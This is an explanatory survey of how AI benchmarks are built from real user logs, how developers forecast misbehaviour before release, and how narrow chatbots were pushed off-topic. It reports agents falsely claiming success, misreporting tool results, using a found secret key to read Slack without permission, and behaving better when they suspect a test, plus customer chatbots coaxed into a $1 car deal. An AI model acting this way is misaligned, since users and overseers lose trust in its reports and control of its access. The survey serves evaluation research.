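Two benchmarks from 2024 established most of the method. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) started with about a million WildChat conversations, already stripped of names and similar details. The researchers discarded requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, near-duplicates, toxic conversations and anything not in English. They kept only one conversation from each device. Three language models rated the difficulty of the remaining requests, and the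 researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They then drew 1,500 at random, keeping the mix of subjects close to WildChat's, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

Most of these requests have no single right answer. One user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some ancient Indian history. For each request, Lin and colleagues used two language models to write a checklist of 5–10 questions, such as whether the essay is long enough. They reviewed the checklists by hand. GPT-4-Turbo then used the checklist to score each answer from 1 to 10.

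In a separate method, the judge compared each answer with those of three other models. For six leading models, the results correlated at 0.98 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. Those ratings came from the site's harder English questions, so the correlation is good evidence about difficult requests but weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

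Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 requests to Chatbot Arena. Their software removed duplicates, longer conversations and requests not in English, then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo gave each request one point for each of seven qualities it had, including being specific, complex and technically demanding. The researchers discarded requests with fewer than six points and topics with a low average, then took two requests from each of 250 remaining topics. Rating all 200,000 requests cost about $500, and testing a model on the final 500 requests costs about $20.

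### Rebuilding an agent's work

An agent changes files and runs commands, so a test has to provide the files and check what the agent did to them. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built *RealClawBench* from work sessions in OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on a user's computer. They rebuilt the files and programs the agent would have had and rewrote the user's message so that it made sense on its own. They also wrote a program to check each task's result, for instance by confirming that a file exists and has the right contents.

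The evaluation's 281 tasks came from 76,155 sessions in which the agent had tools available, or about one task for every 270 sessions. Of the 14 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks (65.8%), followed by GPT-5.5 (65.0%). Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

The grading programs give the same verdict every time and don't favour any model, but they can be too strict about small details. One task asked the agent to stop an error message from leaking access tokens and then to print a confirmation. Some models fixed the leak but failed because they left out the confirmation. Others accidentally deleted important parts of the program they were editing and then reported success, and someone reading only the final message might have believed them.

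*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses the first messages of 178 sessions on K-Dense Web, a research assistant for scientists, with their wording and attached files unchanged. Most of these requests had no known correct answer, so three language models judged the results. A score of 8 out of 10 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. The best of nine models, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 8.04, but whether any model reached 8 depended on the judge.

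K-Bench keeps the files that scientists attached to their requests, and about 70% of the requests had at least one. Files lowered the weaker models' scores by 1.3–1.5 points but made almost no difference to the strongest. A test made only of short typed questions would have hidden that difference. But Brueckner and colleagues discarded everything the scientists wrote after their first message, so K-Bench can't measure how well a model responds to a correction.

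A third design keeps the subjects of real requests and replaces nearly everything else. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) grouped 10.5 million requests to personal AI assistants by meaning and took the 250 largest groups. A language model rejected 17 groups as incoherent and wrote a typical scenario for each of the others. Developers used these scenarios to invent 100 tasks, each with realistic files, some out of date or contradictory. This protects users' privacy but loses their wording and all the uncommon requests. Each task also counts equally, regardless of how many requests were in its group.

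| | Starting material | Tasks | User's own words | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | about 1 million conversations | 1,024 | kept | language model |
| Arena-Hard | 200,000 requests | 500 | kept | language model |
| RealClawBench | 76,155 sessions | 281 | rewritten | programs |
| K-Bench | about 18,000 sessions | 178 | kept | three language models |
| ShellBench | 10.5 million requests | 100 | replaced | language model for 90 tasks, programs for 10 |

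### What the filters remove

Each filter has a sensible purpose, but together they can produce a test whose requests are real but unlike ordinary use. For example, WildBench's 10-token minimum would exclude "how much paint for a bedroom", and its English-only rule removes nearly half of WildChat.

Benchmark makers choose hard requests because easy ones don't separate good models. Li and colleagues tested this by applying their method to WildChat and comparing 250 selected requests with 250 random ones. The selected requests ranked models much as Chatbot Arena's voters did, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.46 for the random ones. That is a strong argument for selection if the aim is to find the better model. It is a poor way to find out how much better the model will seem to users. Suppose 70% of requests are easy, and two models get 99% and 98% of those right. On the hard ones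 they get 60% and 40%:

better model: 0.70 × 99% + 0.30 × 60% = 87.3%

other model: 0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 40% = 80.6%

A test made only of the hard requests would show a gap of 20 points, but users would experience a gap of less than seven.

Selecting difficult requests can also change the mix of subjects. Arena-Hard's rating system favoured technical requests and gave low scores to topics such as flirty texting. According to Lin and colleagues, coding and debugging made up more than 57% of the benchmark. WildBench avoided much of this shift by matching WildChat's mix of subjects after removing the easy requests, but the remaining requests within each subject are still harder than usual.

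Choosing tasks that a program can check removes a different part of real use, such as requests to make a eulogy less stiff. RealClawBench excludes anything that depends on taste, along with many tasks that need private services or a graphical interface. *LiveAgentBench* (2026), which draws on cases users have posted online, keeps only tasks with answers that simple text matching can check, and leaves out questions that an ordinary search could answer.

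Lv and colleagues checked whether their filtering had distorted the mix of requests. They compared the 281 tasks with the original sessions on type of task, number of user messages, tools available and tools used. The differences were all below 0.05 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). But the filtering was likely to favour clearer requests or more easily checked results, and none of the four measures would detect that. Rewriting also fills in what the user left unsaid, and the experiments on instructions that arrive in pieces suggest that models often fail when such details are missing. All the sessions came from employees of one organisation, so even a perfectly preserved mix would represent only that workplace.

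Evaluations leave out sensitive requests for several reasons. WildBench excludes toxic conversations because it measures ability rather than moderation. RealClawBench rejects sessions that its makers couldn't anonymise without changing the task. Replacing the name of the city in the tenant's question about a rent increase, for example, could change the answer. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions and dropped 22 because at least one of the nine models refused the request. They reasonably wanted every model to face the same tasks, but the result contains no information about requests near the models' safety limits.

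If a model succeeded on 80% of the 178 remaining tasks, its success rate on all 200 could be anywhere from 71% to 82%, depending on how it did on the missing 22. Some refusals may also have been correct, so the researchers would need a separate rule for scoring them.

### Common requests and dangerous ones

Weighting by frequency is right for estimating how often users will get a bad answer or deciding which improvement would help the most people. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* illustrates the idea with a bridge whose supports are alternately two and eight metres apart. The average gap is five metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing over the long gaps, so the average gap under their feet is longer:

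0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A test with one question for each skill wrongly gives every weakness equal weight, even though users need some skills more often than others. Logs of real requests can help correct this, but they may contain too few of the tasks that an assistant has already failed at, because users can stop asking for them.

An evaluation shouldn't weight rare requests with serious consequences by how often they occur. Imagine a million requests, of which 100,000 are for recipes and 500 are about a possible overdose. If 2% of the recipes are bad, 2,000 people have a bad meal, but if 4% of the overdose answers are dangerous, 20 people could die. Yet even if every overdose answer were dangerous, the overall success rate would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points.

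A random sample also wouldn't contain enough of these requests to test. The developer would expect to find one overdose question in every 2,000 random requests. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers are dangerous, it would need about 300 answers, none of them dangerous, and finding that many questions at random would take about 600,000 requests. The developer therefore has to search the logs for overdose questions or write them.

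Developers can include extra examples of a rare request and still calculate a realistic average if they record the request's true share and use it as the weight. Lv and colleagues gave rare categories a minimum number of tasks in RealClawBench and defined a score weighted by real use. But several of the 31 subcategories contain only two or three tasks, which can reveal a weakness but are too few to measure how large it is.

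The formula could also include harm as a weight, but someone would then have to decide how many bad recipes count as much as one death. A model could also offset worse overdose advice with better recipes. A separate test for the worst outcomes, with its own pass mark, avoids both problems. A developer can then refuse to release a model that fails this test, whatever its average score.

Koc and colleagues partly do this by marking safety separately from correctness. Of the attempts that got everything else right, 9.9% broke a safety requirement, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply. But each safety requirement is pass or fail, so revealing an appointment counts the same as recommending a duplicate payment. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled way to measure harm. An answer can also fail on safety just because it is incomplete. In one task, 79.5% of attempts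 failed a requirement to keep a child's school pickup covered, which an answer would also fail by never mentioning the pickup.

### Biased judges

Length is a well-known source of bias in language models that judge other models. Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, which raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. WildBench uses a simpler correction that counts a narrow win as a tie if the winning answer is much longer. No single correction will suit every judge, since *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges preferred longer answers but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones.

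Judges may also favour their own work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses why this is hard to measure, since a judge that prefers its own company's models might be right that they are better. Brueckner and colleagues had two judges that were also contestants, and used the other judges' scores to allow for real quality:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − its average for the others) − (the same gap in the other judges' scores)

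The result was +0.11 for Grok 4.5 and +0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 10-point scale. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 5 by only 0.42 points, and both other judges put Claude Opus 5 first. The model names were hidden, but a judge might still recognise a familiar style or favour work that fits its own standards.

The three judges otherwise put the nine models in nearly the same order, though their average scores ranged from 5.4 to 6.4. Such a panel is useful for comparing models, as long as no model judges its own work. It can't show whether a model is good enough for a scientist to rely on, because no scientist graded any of the work.

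Checking a sample of the judge model's verdicts against human ones helps. In ShellBench, the two matched on 89.9% of 278 decisions, but people agreed with only 10 of the 17 verdicts that failed an answer on safety. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also helped to create the tasks and came third, 1.1 points behind the winner, which is too close to treat the order of the top three as settled.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on what it can see. Lv and colleagues asked one language model to judge agents' work from the final message alone, and gave another the record of what the agents had done. The first agreed with human verdicts 32% of the time and the second 82%.

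Even an unbiased judge can apply a rule that users wouldn't care about. A ShellBench task asked agents to choose a restaurant that suited everyone at a dinner and to name the files that supported the choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152, and most of the failures were for not naming all the required files. The request did ask for sources, so the marking was correct, but the 29% pass rate makes it look as if agents chose the wrong restaurant far more often than they did.

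### Old tests and leaked questions

A test becomes less useful when the best models all score about the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that this happens more with older and smaller benchmarks. Test questions can also get into a model's training data (contamination), so a high score may partly reflect memory. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the useful information in an old test then comes mostly from the few questions that are still hard and haven't leaked.

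Tests made from logs are especially likely to end up in training data, because developers also train models on logs. Lin and colleagues therefore arranged for WildChat's makers to keep the chosen conversations out of the public collection. K-Bench's tasks are also private, although the researchers had to send them to nine outside companies, through services set not to store them. The researchers did not remove personal details first or ask each user for permission, relying instead on the platform's terms of service. Because the tasks are private, outsiders cannot test new models on them. Secrecy may also do little to keep a test useful, since *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found no consistent benefit from private questions after accounting for a benchmark's age.

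Replacing the questions regularly works better, and logs make this easier because people keep sending new requests. New questions also reflect changes in what people ask, such as the decline of writing on ChatGPT. Lv and colleagues repeated their process on a later set of 11,638 sessions and got 34 new tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of these and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 61.8%, reversing their earlier order, but the gap is only about three tasks and may be due to chance. To tell a change in requests from a change in models, developers need to keep some old questions and run some older models on each new version of the evaluation.

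### Why artificial tests are still useful

Logs contain only what people have already asked, so they can't supply requests for a feature that nobody has used yet. They also contain few emergencies. Researchers who write their own questions can cover these cases. They can also know the right answers, publish the whole test and, as with simulated users, change one detail at a time.

A different benchmark named *K-Bench* (2026) tests models on artificial high-risk mental health conversations of up to 20 turns. A user simulator plays a patient who reveals signs of danger gradually. The researchers balance the types and levels of risk and include patients at no risk, so the benchmark can show whether a model reacts too strongly to a safe patient or too weakly to one in danger. Using artificial conversations also avoids publishing real messages from people in crisis, which could harm them.

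Like simulated users, artificial tests need to be checked against real use. The mental health researchers compared their patients' language with 50 real conversations, but those were with a voice assistant, and people may type differently from how they talk. *SynAE* (2026) describes two more demanding checks: whether models succeed about as often on artificial tasks as on real ones, and whether they rank in the same order on both. Developers can run both checks on common requests, which have plenty of real examples, but there may be too few real examples of rare and dangerous requests to compare.

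## Estimating how a model will behave before release

A benchmark built from real requests can show which of two models is better. A developer about to release a model also wants to know how often it will misbehave, for example 20 times per 100,000 answers. Tests made of hard or hand-picked questions can't measure that rate.

OpenAI now estimates such rates with deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model responds to real past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method on four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

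### Replaying old conversations

Suppose a tenant asked ChatGPT whether a rent increase was legal, got an answer, and then asked for help replying to the landlord. OpenAI's software removes identifying details, picks one of the tenant's messages at random and deletes everything after it. If it picks the second message, the conversation ends with the request for help and still includes the old model's first answer. The new model then writes the next answer.

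An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. A classifier also checks each answer for 20 known kinds, such as forbidden sexual content or claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't. The share of answers that it flags is the forecast:

predicted rate = flagged answers ÷ simulated answers

After the release, OpenAI runs the same classifier on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates. Some of the classifier's mistakes will affect both rates equally and won't distort the comparison. But if the classifier can't recognise some form of deception, both rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate.

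Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the three earlier models. The researchers left out business accounts, the API, Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the tenant's conversation would be included only if the tenant had pasted in the text of the letter.

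### How accurate the forecasts were

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues first compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use requests that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at kinds of forbidden content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing tests in seven. Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremism, for which those tests recorded a failure rate of zero for every model and so predicted no change. The real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers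 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

It is harder to beat the simple assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Some forecasts were excellent, while others predicted a fall when the rate rose:

| Per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, measured |
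|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Lying about tools" means misreporting or inventing what a tool, such as a web search, returned. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

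The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed a lot, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI considers large changes the most important to predict. But the comparison across all 20 kinds is fairer, because nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and the no-change assumption is bound to do badly on cases chosen because they changed. The method is still useful because it forecast that lying about tools would triple, and a developer who assumed no change would have had no warning.

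The GPT-5.4 forecasts don't show what OpenAI knew when it released the model. The researchers registered a first set before the release, then improved their software and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the results. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has one success, also in retrospect. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model was released. Calculator hacking was the only important new misbehaviour the researchers know of in this period, and it was fairly common, so the result gives little idea of how often the audit would miss something rarer.

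### Why forecasts go wrong

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model for different things, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues took requests that people had sent to GPT-5.4 and had the model answer them again in the replay. The requests were the same, so any remaining error came from the replay. They also compared these simulated answers with GPT-5.4's simulated answers to requests sent to GPT-5.2, which showed the effect of the change in requests.

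The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect differences between the software that ran the model in the simulation and the software behind ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Using the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

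Changes in requests mattered little here, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only about three months apart and people could use them in much the same ways. The method's main limit is that past conversations cannot contain uses that a new ability will create. Before ChatGPT accepted photographs, for example, its logs contained no pictures of worn brake parts, so replaying every past conversation could not have shown OpenAI how a new model would judge one.

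As Vafa and colleagues' framework implies, a better model can also change how often people ask about familiar subjects. If the new model seems good enough to trust with a tax return, people will ask about tax returns more often than they do in the simulation.

The simulation also stops after one answer. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. However, the old model wrote all the earlier answers in each replayed conversation, so the replay could miss a new model's tendency to gradually encourage someone to depend on it. This may partly explain why the forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low.

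Outside researchers can run a rougher version of the method. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for such old requests, but the test covered only OpenAI's models, and WildChat's users had also been using OpenAI's models.

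### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognises a test, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would with real users. To measure this awareness, Williams and colleagues showed whole conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional tests. Features such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py made the traditional tests easy to recognise. Many of the real conversations the model mistook for tests came from people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

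The researchers also read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. In tests of its alignment, it mentioned that someone might be testing it in 1.2–26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. When it continued its own old conversations in a simulation, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. But an unreleased model has to continue conversations that another model began, and might notice the difference.

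Developers can't base every test on real conversations, because some dangerous situations have never come up. They often use Petri, a tool in which one model invents a situation and plays both the user and any software the tested model tries to use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models one of these audits alongside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, a model would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1%.

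To make the audits more convincing, the researchers had the auditor draft several versions of each message, then used a copy of the tested model to critique whatever looked artificial and pick the best version. This raised the figures to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for GPT-5.5. For coding tasks, they also ran the tested model inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code. This raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21% but left the other models at 3% or less. The real conversations in the main comparison were 20 chats from WildChat, so a model could have recognised some audits by their unusual subjects.

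Making the audits more realistic changed their results. In ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests, but in the more realistic ones it more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 was less likely in the realistic audits to take drastic actions nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits also drifted away from the behaviour they were supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. A developer may therefore need ordinary audits to provoke as much misbehaviour as possible, and realistic ones to check whether the misbehaviour depends on an obviously artificial situation.

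### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. If someone asked an agent to tidy a company's database, the replay would need a copy of the database as it was then. Letting an unreleased model work on the real database could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent tries to open a file, for example, the simulator writes what the computer would have returned. The researchers gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. They tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A judge model saw a real and a simulated version of each task and had to identify the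 real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It found 34 such cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, without asking for permission.

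This simulation was less convincing, and the judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning also showed suspicion of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, so some of its good behaviour could have been due to that suspicion. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases, but those tasks could include some in which a model was suspicious and didn't write it down. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about use by its own staff, because outside customers give the model different work.

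### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose a developer replays 100,000 messages and finds no failures of some serious kind. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^100,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000:

(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 0.05

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, but the test can't rule out anything lower. For an assistant that answers 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, that limit still allows 75,000 failures a day:

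0.00003 × 2,500,000,000 = 75,000

If a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of messages tested. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need to test 7.5 billion messages, or three days of traffic, without a failure.

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But the calculation assumes that the test messages are a random sample of what people will send and that the classifier detects every failure. If it detects only half, the limit doubles from 3 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000.

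Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any unlisted kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in their 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that they could expect to find any that occurred in at least 2.9 in 100,000 answers. That is almost the same limit as in the example, despite seven times as many messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

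### Extrapolating from near misses

A test can be useful even if nothing goes wrong, because some answers come closer to failure than others. A language model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a model will comply with each request in a small test, then use the highest probabilities to predict how risky the worst request in a much larger set will be.

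They convert each request's probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier request. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. When the researchers plotted the logarithm of that share against the score, the riskiest requests often fell close to a straight line with a negative slope, a:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Among n requests, the riskiest should score about as high as the level that one request in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

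ψ(n) ≈ −(log n + b) ÷ a

For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test requests gets a harmful answer 0.1% of the time (p = 0.001), and the slope is about −3.3. With that slope, −log p halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold, so p is replaced by its square root. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then get a harmful answer about 3% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 18% of the time.

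Many tiny risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is likely:

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000 ≈ 86%

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very wrong, although the probabilities were mostly tiny. The main experiments also measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes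 less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer.

The method worked for ordinary instructions as well as attacks. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those an operator might write for a medical or sales assistant. They predicted the highest probability that the model would choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that increased its power. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

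In all these experiments, the test requests and the later ones came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast works only if the line stays straight beyond the test and the test includes the kinds of request that will turn out to be riskiest. They tried the method on WildChat messages marked as toxic, predicting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. If one request in a hundred million makes a model comply with something dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain no such request, but ten billion real ones will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to a million harmless requests may not predict them.

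Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model to make its failures easier to predict. On the toxic messages, lightly retraining a small model reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2. They tested this only on new requests of the kinds they had trained on, so it doesn't solve the problem of requests nobody has thought of.

*Importance sampling* is another way to measure rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from an unsafe version of a model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and then correcting the estimate for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needs far fewer samples, but it only estimates the risk of requests the tester already has. Schwarzer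 and Niekum also warn that deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous even during a test.

### How many requests will be of a new kind?

A developer can't list the kinds of request that nobody has sent yet, but can estimate how common they will be. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) notes. Their estimate needs only two numbers:

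chance that the next request is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ requests seen

Suppose the library from the earlier examples sorts its assistant's first 2,000 requests into kinds. Forty kinds, including the question about the landlord's letter, appear exactly once. The chance that the next request is of a new kind is then about 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2%.

This works because 40 of the 2,000 requests have no others of the same kind in the library. Any of those 40 would have been new if it had arrived last, so 2% is a reasonable guess for the chance that the next request will be of a new kind.

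The estimate assumes that every request is drawn independently from the same unchanging mix. Suppose the library then lets visitors upload photographs, and 10% of requests soon include a picture of a damaged book or an old family document. The first 2,000 requests contained no photographs because nobody could send one. The 2% was a good estimate for the old service, but a new feature, a new group of users or a change in the law can make it far too low, and collecting more requests from before the change wouldn't correct it.

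The estimate also depends on how finely the library sorts its requests. If every question about a different book counts as a new kind, nearly all kinds will appear only once and the estimate will be close to 100%. With only five broad kinds, the estimate will be close to zero. One visitor who asks the same odd question three times can also make a rare kind look more common, so it would be better to count each kind once per person. Clio's groups of unlisted uses don't work for this calculation, because Clio deletes the smallest ones.

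### Trying the model on real users

Unlike these methods, a small trial shows how people will react to the new model, because participants read its answers, reply to them and decide what to ask next.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank uses simulations and live trials to test an assistant that helps customers with their bank cards. Because hand-written tests cover only situations that somebody thought of, Nubank also has simulated customers talk to each new version, with invented results in place of data from its real banking systems. The most promising versions go on to an A/B test with real customers.

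The bank tested 29 configurations of openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, without exposing customers to a bad one. In the live trial that followed, the chosen model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.8 percentage points, but did not significantly change how likely customers were to recommend the service. Only a live trial with real customers could measure their willingness to recommend the service or reveal a fault in the connection to the bank's own systems.

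Simulated and real scores rose and fell together across four earlier versions of Nubank's assistant, which is encouraging, but four versions are a very small sample. The assistant also has a narrow job, so Nubank can list most of what customers want to do with a card. The makers of a general assistant would have to simulate a much wider range of requests, from help with tax returns to support with grief.

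A trial can also be too small to find rare failures. If 10,000 people each send ten messages a day for a week, the developer gets 700,000 messages, about as many as in the GPT-5.4 simulation. Staged release deals with this by giving the model to larger and larger groups and checking the results before each increase. One percent of 2.5 billion daily messages is 25 million. A failure that happens once in a million messages would occur about 25 times on the first day of such a stage, and if there were none at all, the 95% limit would fall to about 300 a day at full scale:

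3 ÷ 25,000,000 × 2,500,000,000 = 300

Those 25 failures would happen to real people, and the developer would learn from them only if a classifier flagged them or someone complained. A live trial can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's did when users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Staged release is the only one of these methods that can show what large numbers of people do with a new ability over weeks or months. It works better if the developer chooses accounts at random, since people who join a waiting list are unusually keen. Even a release to a random 1% of users may miss uses that spread by word of mouth, because most of those users' friends won't have the new model yet.

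The first stage can take place inside the company. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff could use it as a coding agent, then restricted its use for a time before giving more staff access. OpenAI says this experience shaped the safeguards for the public release, including a system that monitors the model for misaligned behaviour when it uses tools. Staff use can reveal problems such as an agent taking secret keys without asking, but it won't show what people outside the company, such as a tenant facing a rent increase, will ask.

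## Setting and enforcing the scope of a deployed model

An operator can deal with requests nobody planned for by narrowing the assistant's scope so that it declines them. This is hard to do well because a shop's chatbot often runs on a general language model that can also write poems and computer programs, and customers repeatedly discover this.

### Narrow products that customers treated as general

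In December 2023, people discovered that the sales chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, would handle Python scripts and suggest rival car makes, as Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports. The company Fullpath had built the chatbot on ChatGPT. One visitor, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealer did not honour the agreement, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026).

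Much of the evidence is screenshots. When The Autopian tried Fullpath's chatbots about a day later, they refused anything that wasn't about cars, so the site could not confirm what others had posted. But Fullpath's chief executive confirmed that people had spent hours provoking the chatbot. According to Gizmodo Australia, he said the logs contained many attempts that the chatbot had resisted, and that Fullpath could use them to strengthen its limits. The company also shut the chatbot down on that dealer's site, according to a Business Insider report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

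In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp asked the chatbot of DPD, a British delivery company, about a missing parcel. He went off-topic only after it failed to help. He then asked for a joke, a poem about bad automated customer service, and some swearing, and the chatbot supplied all three, BusinessLIVE (2024) reports. DPD told reporters that an error had occurred after a system update and that it had disabled the AI part of the chatbot, according to Fortune (2024). It also said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years.

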